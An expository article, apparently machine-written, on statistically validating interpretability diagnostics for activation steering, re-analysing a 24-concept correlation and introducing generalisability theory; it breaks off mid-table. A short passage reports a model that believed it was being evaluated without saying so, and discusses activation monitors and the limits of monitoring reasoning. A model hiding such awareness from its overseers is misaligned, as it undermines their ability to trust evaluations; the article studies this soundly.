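# Validating interpretability diagnostics on small, hand-picked sets of concepts

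## What an interpretability diagnostic is and how one is validated

An interpretability diagnostic is a measurement of an AI model's internals that researchers use to predict something that takes more work to observe. The usual example is steering, which means pushing a language model towards some concept. A quick measurement of the model's internal state may let a researcher predict whether the push will work without running the full experiment. The outcome being predicted, here the size of the steering effect, is called the criterion. Researchers usually argue for a diagnostic by showing that it correlates highly with its criterion over a set of concepts, called the concept sample. This sample tends to be small, and the researchers tend to have picked it themselves. Working out what the correlation shows about other concepts is a problem of sampling and measurement as much as of neural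 networks. Psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, has studied such problems for more than a century.

### Inside the model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, beyond watching its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a long list of numbers for each token. Interpretability methods study these numbers, which are called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in this research, has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token at each layer. A language model converts the final layer's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

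A list of 2,304 numbers is also a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that an activation lying further along the direction carries more of the concept. The simplest way to find such a direction is to collect texts that express the concept and texts that do not, average the activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other:

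w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations from the two groups. The result w can serve as a steering vector. As the model generates text, the researcher replaces each activation h at some layer with h + αw, where α sets the strength. This should shift the output towards the concept, but if α is too large, the quality of the text drops.

A probe is a simple classifier that uses the same activations to detect a concept. It learns from labelled examples to separate texts with the concept from texts without it. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, and Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

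Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the concept in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. A language model typically then writes a description of each feature, and researchers can pick whichever one seems to match the concept they want and use it for detection or steering.

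### Why a diagnostic needs validating at all

A method that detects a concept well may not steer well, even though both jobs use a direction for the same concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods on both jobs in *AXBENCH*, using 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma models. For detection, they report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores above one without it (0.5 is guessing). For steering, a language model graded the steered text, and the overall score runs from 0 to 2.

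| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, selected for best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Probes detect concepts very well but hardly steer. The two SAE rows are more informative, because selecting features for detection raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering very slightly worse. A validation has to establish that, within a single method, the concepts that score higher on detection also steer better. These averages don't show whether that is true, because they only compare methods with one another.

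### The usual procedure

1. The researcher chooses a set of concepts, writes prompts for each and notes the right answers. For geography, "Japan is located in" goes with "Asia".
2. For every concept the researcher computes the diagnostic, for instance the share of prompts on which some readout of one layer already gives the right answer. This can be as cheap as one pass of each prompt through the model.
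3. The researcher measures the criterion. That means building a steering vector for each concept, adding it at various layers or strengths, and recording how far the output moves.
4. Each concept now has two numbers and makes one point on a scatter plot. The researcher reports the correlation over those points.

Billa (2026) followed this pattern in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, testing a steering diagnostic on 24 concept families using the change in a target word's probability as the criterion.

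Another of Billa's correlations rests on 130 points, one for each of the 26 layers of a single model in each of five concept families. These points may be respectable evidence about a new layer, but they amount to a sample of only five when the question is how a new concept would behave. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a later paper, uses both sets of figures as reference points and keeps them strictly separate.

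Step 4 relies mostly on two correlation coefficients. Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of two quantities by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation, usually written ρ, applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how well the order of the concepts agrees on the two scales. For example, if five concepts had diagnostic scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and steering effects of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.60, the order would agree perfectly and ρ would be 1. Pearson's correlation would be only about 0.75, because four of the concepts barely steer and the fifth steers strongly. The diagnostic would therefore predict the strength of the steering effect much less well than a perfect ρ suggests.

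A confidence interval shows how much a correlation might have differed with other concepts. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. By the standard approximation, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 has an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98 over ten concepts and 0.85 to 0.93 over a hundred. The calculation assumes that the sample was drawn at random from the target population, meaning all the concepts and models to which a user wants the result to apply. Hand-picked concepts are not a random sample, so the interval accounts for chance variation but not for the effect of how the researcher chose them.

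Reliability is how consistent a measurement stays when the prompts, random seeds or other conditions change (psychometricians call these sources of variation facets). Random error in either the diagnostic or the criterion pulls the correlation between them towards zero. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect diagnostic will on average correlate with it at only √0.64, or 0.8. A noisy criterion, such as a steering test, can therefore produce a low correlation even when the diagnostic is good.

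Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts a separately observed outcome. The textbook example is a university entrance test, whose scores are compared with students' grades a year later. The equivalent here would be to fix the diagnostic and all its settings before steering concepts that weren't used to design it. Many published validations instead correlate two sets of measurements from the same concepts.

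### Why the samples are small and hand-picked

Each point on the scatter plot requires an experiment. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, then generated text for 10 instructions at 14 steering strengths. For one method and one layer, that makes 140 passages per concept, or 70,000 across 500 concepts. A language model graded each passage for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. For lack of resources, the team ran full finetuning, one of its comparison methods, on only 20 of the 500 concepts.

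Computing cost can't be the whole explanation, though. The text cost under $0.00006 an example, and Billa's analysis across concepts took about two hours per model on a single graphics card. That budget would have covered many more concepts. A study like this is presumably limited by a shortage of concepts that fit its design.

Billa's controlled families each have two possible answers, about 22 items per answer and a consistent template. Every right answer is a single token because the diagnostic reads one token at a time; Billa chose such tasks as "the cleanest measurement setting". When Billa compared families that differed in prompt format and number of answers, the correlation was +0.18 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Billa's explanation is that the differences in task structure hid the signal, which is a reason to control them. But a user's own concepts will differ in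 these same ways, so the +0.18 may be the more relevant number for that user.

Past success also influences which concepts researchers choose. Steering research developed around concepts on which steering worked, such as refusal and truthfulness, and a researcher who wants a clear result has an incentive to include some known successes and some concepts on which steering is expected to fail. That widens the spread of scores, which by itself can raise a correlation. Psychometricians call this range enhancement, and they call the opposite, a narrowed spread, range restriction. A large sample isn't necessarily neutral either. Wu and colleagues drew their 500 concepts from a list of SAE feature descriptions, and they warn that such lists often lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

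### Three inferences from one correlation

Suppose a diagnostic correlates at 0.9 with steering effects over twenty concepts, such as capital cities, opposites and plurals, in a two-billion-parameter model. Readers may want to apply that result in quite different settings.

The smallest generalization is to another concept of the same kind, such as past tenses, in the same model and with the same style of prompt. This raises the usual sampling questions of whether the twenty concepts were typical of their kind and whether there were enough of them. Testing more concepts of the same kind would settle both.

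Generalizing from plurals to deception is harder. Deception has no single right word and can run over several paragraphs. Even labelling the examples is hard, because the same false sentence can be a lie in one context and an honest mistake in another. Testing another two hundred capital cities would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't show whether the diagnostic works on deception. That evidence has to come from deception itself, or from concepts that resemble it in the respects that matter for the diagnostic, and it isn't obvious in advance which respects those are.

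A reader may also apply a diagnostic to the same concept in a different model. To save money, Billa recommends screening concepts on a small model before steering a larger one, but adds that the cut-off scores may need adjusting for larger models. The concepts could therefore keep the same ranking while the meaning of a given score changes. The largest model in Billa's steering experiments has eight billion parameters.

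People who work on safety often need the last two steps together, because they care about deception in the largest models but their diagnostics were validated on plurals in small ones.

### What depends on it

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If outputs and written reasoning reveal less, tools that read activations have to detect more.

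Some of these tools turn activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. With it, Anthropic found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Lindsey thinks the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that reads activations directly. Many monitoring techniques are still new, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls their efficacy and limits "poorly understood" in its *Technical primer* (2026).

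A team building an activation monitor has to choose a layer, a readout and an alarm threshold for each behaviour it wants to catch. It cannot stage a genuine deception every time it wants to check one of those choices, so it will rely on easier measurements. Its choices will then depend on whatever concepts someone happened to use to validate those measurements.

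## A published correlation re-examined: 24 concepts and a steering diagnostic

Billa's steering study is a good one to re-examine because Billa published the numbers behind it. The main result is a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model, between a diagnostic that takes little compute and the size of a steering effect. For Gemma-2-2B, where the correlation is 0.86, an appendix lists the diagnostic value and the effect size for 24 concepts. Readers can use these to recompute the correlation, see which concepts it depends on most, and estimate how far off the diagnostic would be on a new concept.

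### The diagnostic and the criterion

A language model's output matrix turns the final layer's activations into token scores. Applying it to a middle layer's activations, a technique called the logit lens, shows which token would score highest if the model stopped there. Billa's diagnostic, A_lin, is the share of prompts on which this early readout ranks the right token first. It needs no training. For arithmetic on Gemma-2-2B, A_lin stays at or near zero up to layer 20, jumps to 0.26 at layer 21 and peaks at 0.69 at layer 23.

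The criterion, ΔP, is the change in a target token's probability under steering. Billa builds each steering vector from the difference in means between prompts whose correct answer is the target and prompts with other answers. A ΔP of 0.198 means steering raised the target token's probability by 19.8 percentage points.

Billa compares concepts by the highest A_lin and the highest ΔP that each reaches at any layer. The correlation across concepts is therefore about whether a concept can be steered at some layer, not which layer to steer.

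### Why the two might go together

Suppose u is the row of the output matrix that belongs to the token "Asia". The model's score for "Asia" is roughly the product u · h, where h is the activation. Steering adds αw to h, so the score changes by

α (u · w)

So steering works if the steering vector w points in much the same direction as u. Billa argues that a high A_lin makes this likely. If a layer's activations read out as "Asia" on prompts about Japan and "Europe" on prompts about France, subtracting the France average from the Japan average should leave a direction that favours "Asia". If the layer instead holds the continent in some other form, a probe might still find the difference between the groups, but adding that difference to the activations wouldn't push the model towards the word. The formula ignores the model's normalisation step and everything that later layers do, so it is more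 reliable near the end of the network than in the middle.

The best evidence for this account comes from comparing layers within a single concept. Billa did this for five families: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the months, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. Billa reports that a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, while steering worked only late in the network. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer gave a ΔP of 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The gap was much smaller for arithmetic, where the same two layers gave 0.113 and 0.130.

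Billa excluded the final layer, where the readout behaves oddly. Among the remaining layers, choosing by A_lin gave the best steering effect, or very nearly, in all five families. But always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, would have matched this in three families and given 92% and 79% of the best effect in the other two. Both A_lin and the steering effect rise with depth, so Billa checked whether depth alone could explain their correlation. Controlling for depth left a Pearson correlation of 0.51 over the 130 combinations of layer and family, so depth doesn't fully explain it.

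An earlier paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), found something similar with a different kind of steering vector. It describes an output score for SAE features, which measures how well a feature's effect on the model's output matches the tokens that the logit lens associates with it. Discarding features with low scores raised the average success of steering compared with discarding the same number at random, even among the later layers. Success again meant producing words related to the concept. Together, the two studies make the mechanism fairly believable for concepts that show up as particular words.

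It's less clear that the same mechanism explains the differences between concepts. Within arithmetic, the model's ability to do the sums is the same whichever layer a researcher examines, so only the way each layer represents them can vary. Concepts also differ in how well the model has learned them. If a model hardly ever answers "inedible", A_lin for that word will be low, and steering towards it will probably be hard, whatever the geometry. On two models with other architectures, Billa found that peak A_lin closely tracked the share of prompts the model answered correctly. Accuracy on the same prompts would therefore be a useful rival diagnostic, and measuring it requires no access to the model's internals.

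Billa also measured the proposed mechanism more directly, by applying the output matrix to the steering vector and recording how highly the target token ranked. On Gemma-2-2B, over the 24 concepts and three of the original families, this measure's correlation with the steering effect was 0.73, compared with 0.86 for A_lin. If only alignment with the output mattered, the direct measure should correlate at least as strongly. The rank may be noisier, or A_lin may also reflect how reliably the model gets the answers right.

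### From 0.18 to 0.86

Billa's first comparison of concepts produced the correlation of 0.18, with a p-value of 0.54. If the two quantities were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur more than half the time. Together, the two figures imply a sample of about 14 families. Billa then built 25 controlled two-answer families, with about 88 prompts per answer. One of them, edible/inedible, has no steering result for Gemma-2-2B. Across the other 24, the correlation was 0.86.

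There is a good case for this step, because the number of prompts per steering target varied widely across the five original families. Billa's target for arithmetic was "9", the right answer to 74 prompts. The target for sequences, "November", had 10 prompts, while "thin" for word changes had 4 and "dark" for analogies had 3. An average over three prompts is mostly noise, so no diagnostic can predict the effect of the resulting vector. The number of answers also matters, because subtracting "everything that isn't November" gives a less distinct direction than subtracting one clear alternative.

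But a user can remove only some of these complications. Someone with three prompts can write eighty more, whereas forcing deception into a choice between two single words would change what is being tested. The new families removed both kinds at once, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.18 to 0.86 came from better measurement and how much from easier concepts. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the gap is nearly three standard errors if the first sample did contain 14 families.

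Billa also changed the design after seeing a null result. This is a normal way to do research, but it means the pattern first appeared in these 24 families. A second batch of families, built to the same plan with the cut-offs already fixed, would be a proper test of the pattern.

### The 24 pairs

The table gives Billa's values for Gemma-2-2B, split at an A_lin of 0.1. Twelve concepts happen to fall on each side.

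| Above 0.1 | A_lin | ΔP | Below 0.1 | A_lin | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 | big / small | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 | fast / slow | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| mammal / bird | 0.415 | 0.132 | hard / soft | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 | indoor / outdoor | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 | wet / dry | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 | loud / quiet | 0.011 | 0.000 |
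| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 | land / water | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| sweet / sour | 0.176 | 0.032 | round / flat | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| singular / plural | 0.142 | 0.050 | heavy / light | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| day / night | 0.131 | 0.064 | ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 | dangerous / safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| hot / cold | 0.108 | 0.024 | natural / artificial | 0.000 | 0.000 |

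Recomputing Spearman's correlation from these figures gives 0.855, which agrees with the published 0.86 given the rounding in the table.

The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation r is to convert it to another scale, Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the sampling error is close to normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n concepts. Here z is 1.27 and the standard error is 0.22. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to correlations gives a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.94. The interval extends further below the estimate than above it because a correlation can't exceed 1.

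That formula is for Pearson's correlation. For rank correlations and similar measures, statisticians often use a larger standard error, √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)). *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* cites work by Bonett and Wright and by Ruscio in which intervals of this kind had fairly accurate coverage. The following table shows both versions for all the concepts and for those above each of two cut-offs that Billa also used.

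| Concepts | Number | Spearman | Standard interval | Wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.855 | 0.69 to 0.94 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| A_lin above 0.05 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.21 to 0.89 |
| A_lin above 0.1 | 12 | 0.52 | −0.07 to 0.84 | −0.12 to 0.86 |

With twelve concepts, the data are consistent with almost anything from no relationship to a strong one. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the standard formula assumes a bell-shaped cloud of points, whereas these points form a dense clump near zero with a loose scatter above it. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* gives an example of this problem, a correlation of 0.49 over 17 cases with outliers. The formula gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.79, while bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times, gives −0.19 to 0.87.

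### What the floor contributes

The drop in correlation from 0.855 to 0.52 is the floor effect. In discussing the paper's limitations, Billa acknowledges that concepts with an A_lin near zero "trivially" have almost no steering effect, and gives the lower correlation for concepts above 0.1. On some of the larger models, the correlation above that cut-off stays much higher. Someone who reads only the abstract will see only correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

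We can work out how much the floor contributes on Gemma-2-2B by shuffling the steering effects at random within the twelve high concepts and within the twelve low ones. A_lin would then carry no information about the effects except whether a concept is high or low, but the correlation over all 24 would still average 0.67. A diagnostic that only sorted concepts into two bins would therefore reproduce most of the published correlation.

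Ecologists have faced a related problem. Connor, Barberán and Clauset (2017), in *Using null models to infer microbial co-occurrence networks*, re-examined counts of soil microbes at 151 sites, where 85% of the entries were zero. Spearman's formula gives all the zeros the same rank, so two microbes that were absent from many of the same sites could look strongly related. Breaking the ties at random reduced the share of microbes joined in a single network from 86% to 18% at one threshold.

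The same remedy would lower the correlation in Billa's data only from 0.855 to about 0.851 on average, because few of the values are exactly tied. But the low concepts are all close together on both scales, and ranks discard how close they are. Within the lower twelve, the Spearman correlation is 0.74, higher than in the upper twelve, but every steering effect there lies between 0 and 2.4 percentage points. The order of land/water, round/flat and heavy/light counts as much as the order of concepts that steer well, although no user would care about it.

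The floor can still be useful, because a researcher may want to know that steering will fail. Under Billa's guidelines, a peak A_lin below 0.05 means a negligible effect and one above 0.1 means that steering is likely to be viable. The first guideline holds up well on these data, since none of the eight concepts below 0.05 moved the target by as much as one percentage point. The second is less reliable, since only five of the twelve concepts above 0.1 moved the target by more than 13 points, and the other seven moved it by between 0.6 and 6.4. So A_lin looks much better at ruling concepts out than at picking good ones, though Billa set the cut-offs partly on this same model.

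### Concepts that break the pattern

The full correlation stays between 0.84 and 0.91 when any one concept is left out. Among concepts above the cut-off, the correlation ranges from 0.44 without he/she to 0.64 without plant/animal. Dropping both plant/animal and even/odd raises that correlation from 0.52 to 0.78. Those two concepts had high values of A_lin but little steering effect, so they are the ones a user of the diagnostic would want to understand.

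Billa attributes the even/odd result to a steering vector that doesn't point toward the word "odd". When Billa applied the output matrix to the vector, "odd" ranked about 15,000th out of about 256,000 tokens. For metal/wood and solid/liquid, the target ranked first. The even/odd vector is also short, with a length of 14 compared with 133 for metal/wood, so it may have steered the model only weakly in any direction.

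The definition of A_lin may explain how a layer can read out the right word on a quarter of the prompts when the steering vector points elsewhere. With two equally common answers, a layer that read out "even" on every prompt would be right half the time, for a score of 0.5. Both groups of prompts would contain the same push towards "even", so subtracting one average from the other would cancel it. A_lin would be high and the steering vector useless. No family in the table scores above 0.5, though plant/animal is close at 0.489. The published averages can't show whether this happened, but scoring the two answers separately would.

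The reported effects for gender conflict. The table lists he/she with a ΔP of 0.151, one of the largest effects. In the discussion, Billa gives the same family as an example of failure, with a ΔP of 0.012, and explains that the probability of "she" was already about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But a probability of 0.4 can still rise by 0.6, three times the largest effect in the table. The two figures may come from different runs. Smaller discrepancies, such as 0.003 and 0.006 for even/odd, make no real difference, but putting 0.012 into the table lowers the correlation over all 24 concepts to 0.77, and over the twelve above the cut-off from 0.52 to 0.14.

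The published correlations match the tabulated value, so Billa presumably used that value. But a single uncertain entry can remove most of the relationship among the concepts that steer at all, as one should roughly expect with twelve data points.

### Predicting one new concept

To predict how large the effect will be on a new concept, a user needs Pearson's correlation instead of ranks. Over the 24 concepts it is 0.78, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.90, and the best-fitting line is

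ΔP = 0.002 + 0.29 × A_lin

Without the diagnostic, the best guess for a new concept would be the average effect, 4.7 percentage points. The typical error would be the standard deviation of the effects, which is 6.2 points. Using the line leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, so the typical error shrinks to √(1 − r²) of the standard deviation:

√(1 − 0.78²) ≈ 0.63

That is about 4 points. *Correlation and prediction* (1993), an article for orthodontists, argues for judging correlations by this percentage reduction in error, here 37%, instead of by r². By that measure, a correlation must reach 0.87 to halve the error. Anyone who took the headline 0.86 for a Pearson correlation would therefore expect the error to be nearly halved.

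The 63% is also slightly optimistic, because the same concepts were used to fit the line and to test it. A fairer check is to leave out each concept in turn, fit the line to the other 23 and predict the missing one. The typical error is then 4.4 points, which is 70% of the 6.3-point error from guessing the average of the other 23.

The errors are spread very unevenly. The typical miss is 0.7 points for the twelve concepts below the cut-off, because there is little effect to predict, and 6.2 points for the twelve above it, where the average effect is only 8.6 points. The worst case is plant/animal, for which a line fitted to the other concepts predicts an effect of 17.4 points, but the actual effect was 3.8.

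For a new two-answer concept with an A_lin of 0.3, the line predicts an effect of 8.9 points. The 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result for a single new concept 95% of the time, runs from 0.4 to 17.5 points. Steering does nothing useful at the bottom of that range, and at the top it works about as well as on any concept in the table except Europe/Asia. The interval also assumes that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, but it is visibly larger among the high concepts, so the real uncertainty at 0.3 is probably greater.

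### Dangerous and safe

The family closest to a safety concept is dangerous/safe. Its A_lin was 0.000 and its steering effect was 0.001, so the diagnostic correctly predicted no effect. Removing this family lowers the full correlation only from 0.855 to 0.841.

An A_lin of zero is hard to interpret. Connor and colleagues describe the same problem with their own zeros, since a microbe might be missing from a soil sample because it can't live there, because a competitor drove it out, or because the test failed to detect its DNA. Similarly, Gemma-2-2B may not distinguish dangerous things from safe ones on these prompts, or it may do so without ever making "dangerous" or "safe" its first choice for the next word. The second explanation is plausible because A_lin for arithmetic was zero at layer 18, yet a more flexible probe recovered the right answer on 88% of prompts.

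A safety team would also use a different criterion, which is whether steering made the model more cautious around a dangerous request. A model can become more cautious without using the word "dangerous". The result for this family is evidence that Billa's method doesn't make one word more likely in one small model, but it is very weak evidence about whether A_lin would identify a direction that changes how a model handles danger. None of the other 23 families concerns lying, concealment or harm.

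## Concepts as a random sample: generalisability theory

The confidence intervals around the 24-concept correlation are calculated as if Billa's word pairs were a random draw from a larger set, although Billa chose them. Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the 1960s, because they test people on a few words, faces or exam questions and then draw conclusions about language, prejudice or ability. Generalisability theory, which grew out of mental testing, treats each condition of a measurement as one of many that could equally well have been used, and estimates how much the results vary across each kind of condition. For interpretability, these estimates show how much a comparison of diagnostics depends on the chosen concepts, and how little rerunning the same concepts on more models reduces that dependence.

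### Words as a fixed effect

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* begins with two possible titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but the six words justify it only if they can represent all other nouns and verbs.

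Edmund Coleman, a psycholinguist, raised this problem in 1964. According to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Herbert Clark's 1973 paper "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" brought it to prominence. Suppose 30 people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and read the nouns faster. A standard test compares the size of that gap with how much it varies from person to person. Now suppose that nouns are no easier in general, but these ten happen to be short and familiar. Nearly everyone will read them faster, so the gap will vary little between people and easily pass the test. Testing 300 people will only make the result look more certain, because the extra people read the same twenty words.

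Statisticians call a factor fixed if its levels are the only ones of interest, and random if its levels stand for a larger set. Clark complained that researchers treated people as random and words as fixed in their calculations, but wrote their conclusions as if both were random. Treating words as fixed is appropriate when a study can include every word of interest, such as the names of the twelve months.

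Clark's remedy combines two tests. F₁ compares the gap with its variation across people, and F₂ compares it with its variation across words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂. If F₁ is 20 and F₂ is 4, min F′ is only 3.3, so strong consistency across people can't make up for weak consistency across words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often each test finds an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone did so at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time at the usual 5% threshold. When words differ little from one another, however, min F′ is too cautious and will miss some real effects.

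Judd, Westfall and Kenny revived the argument for social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Tests of implicit attitudes show participants photographs of particular Black and white people, but researchers seldom allow for the possibility that other photographs might have given different results. They proposed a single statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as random factors. Tal Yarkoni went further in *The generalizability crisis*, where he argued that psychologists also mean to generalise over tasks and research sites but rarely treat those as random either.

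A validation study with few concepts has the same structure, with models in place of people and concepts in place of words. If a diagnostic does well on ten concepts because those concepts suit it, it may do well on them in many models.

### How the theory divides up error

Classical test theory splits an observed score into a true score and a single error term. Lee Cronbach and colleagues proposed splitting the error by source in 1963, and gave the full theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the book's central idea, which is that someone who makes a decision from a test score would usually have accepted a score from other questions, another examiner or another day. The ideal score would be the person's average over all of these acceptable observations, which Cronbach and colleagues call the universe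 score. Reliability is then how accurately the observed score estimates the universe score.

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the method through an invented investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well students write. The students are the object of measurement, meaning the things she wants to tell apart. Essay prompts and raters are facets, since she would accept other prompts and other raters. Smith first runs a generalisability study (G study), in which every student writes on every prompt and every rater marks every essay. From the marks she estimates how much variance each source contributes:

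| Source | Variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | Differences in average writing ability |
| Prompts | 0.06 | Some prompts are harder for everyone |
| Raters | 0.02 | Some raters are stricter with everyone |
| Students × prompts | 0.15 | Students rank differently on different prompts |
| Students × raters | 0.04 | Students rank differently with different raters |
| Prompts × raters | 0.00 | Some raters are stricter on some prompts |
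| Residual | 0.12 | Combinations of all three, and everything else |

She then uses these variance components in a decision study (D study) to predict how well a particular test would work. Suppose the test has three prompts and two raters. Averaging over three prompts divides the student-by-prompt variance by three, averaging over two raters divides the student-by-rater variance by two, and the residual shrinks by a factor of six. The error in ranking students is therefore 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.09, and the generalisability coefficient is

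G = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

This sum has no separate terms for prompts and raters, because a hard prompt lowers every student's mark without changing the ranking. Those terms would matter if Smith had to compare each student with a pass mark. Including them raises the error to 0.12 and lowers the coefficient to 0.68.

The components also show where extra effort would help most. Doubling the prompts to six raises G from 0.74 to 0.82, while doubling the raters to four raises it only to 0.78. Real data can be less favourable than Smith's. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers questioned each of 20 disaster survivors and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84 and the survivor-by-interviewer variance was 1.82, so a survivor's anxiety score depended about as much on who asked the questions as on the survivor.

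Smith treats prompts as random. Brennan's other investigator, Sam Jones, will always use the same three prompts, so for Jones they are fixed. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* gives a convenient rule for telling the two apart. A facet is random if any other set of conditions of the same size would have served as well, and fixed if the conditions in the study are all the ones that matter. Once the prompts are fixed, a student who does especially well on them really is better at what Jones wants to measure. The student-by-prompt variance therefore moves from the error to the numerator:

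G = (0.25 + 0.05) / (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.04) = 0.88

The coefficient has risen from 0.74 to 0.88 without any change in the data. Brennan points out that, in exchange, Jones can no longer justify conclusions about other prompts. If Jones fixed the raters too, the error would be zero by definition, which Brennan rightly calls nonsensical.

### Repeating one concept's score

The arithmetic also works when the objects of measurement are not people. Shavelson and Webb credit Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal with a principle of symmetry, which lets a researcher treat any part of the design as the object of measurement and the other parts as facets. Interpretability researchers can use this principle in two quite different ways.

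One is to make concepts the object, with prompts and random seeds as facets. The coefficient for a steering effect would then be

G = v_c / (v_c + v_cp/n_p + v_cs/n_s + v_res/(n_p n_s))

where v_c is the variance between concepts, v_cp and v_cs measure how much the concepts' order changes with the prompts and with the seeds, v_res is the residual, and n_p and n_s are the numbers of prompts and seeds. Smith's table would serve as it stands, with concepts replacing students and seeds replacing raters. For a measurement without randomness, such as A_lin, the seed terms disappear.

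This is the reliability that limits how high the correlation between diagnostic and criterion can be. The term v_cp/n_p explains why Billa's first comparison across concepts, which had families with only three or four prompts, was so noisy. The formula also shows why researchers should report which conditions changed between measurements. Rerunning the same prompts with new seeds treats the prompts as fixed, so the result will usually look more repeatable than it would with new prompts.

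This coefficient doesn't apply to concepts outside the study, however high it is. A researcher could measure A_lin and the steering effect almost perfectly for 24 concepts and still not know whether one predicts the other for a 25th.

### Comparing diagnostics on other concepts

To learn about other concepts, researchers have to treat concepts as a facet. The objects are now the diagnostics, such as linear probe accuracy (A_lin) and the share of prompts the model answers correctly. Each diagnostic gets a score on each concept in each model. This score has to be computable for a single concept, so it can't be a correlation across concepts. It could be how closely the diagnostic predicted that concept's steering effect, or how much of the best possible effect a researcher would get by using the diagnostic to choose a layer.

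The coefficient is

G = v_d / (v_d + v_dc/n_c + v_dm/n_m + v_res/(n_c n_m))

- v_d is the variance between the diagnostics' universe scores, meaning their averages over all the concepts and models in the target population.
- v_dc is the diagnostic-by-concept variance. It is large if one diagnostic is better for some concepts and a rival is better for others.
- v_dm is the same thing for models.
- v_res is what remains, including cases where a diagnostic does unusually well on one concept in one model.
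- n_c and n_m are the numbers of concepts and models in the study.

Billa's comparison of layers illustrates v_dc in practice. A_lin was a far better guide than probe accuracy for sequences but only slightly better for arithmetic, so a study that happened to include only arithmetic would have found almost no difference between the diagnostics.

An invented example with one model shows how researchers estimate such variances. Three diagnostics each get a score out of ten on four concepts:

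| Diagnostic | Capitals | Plurals | Opposites | Months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

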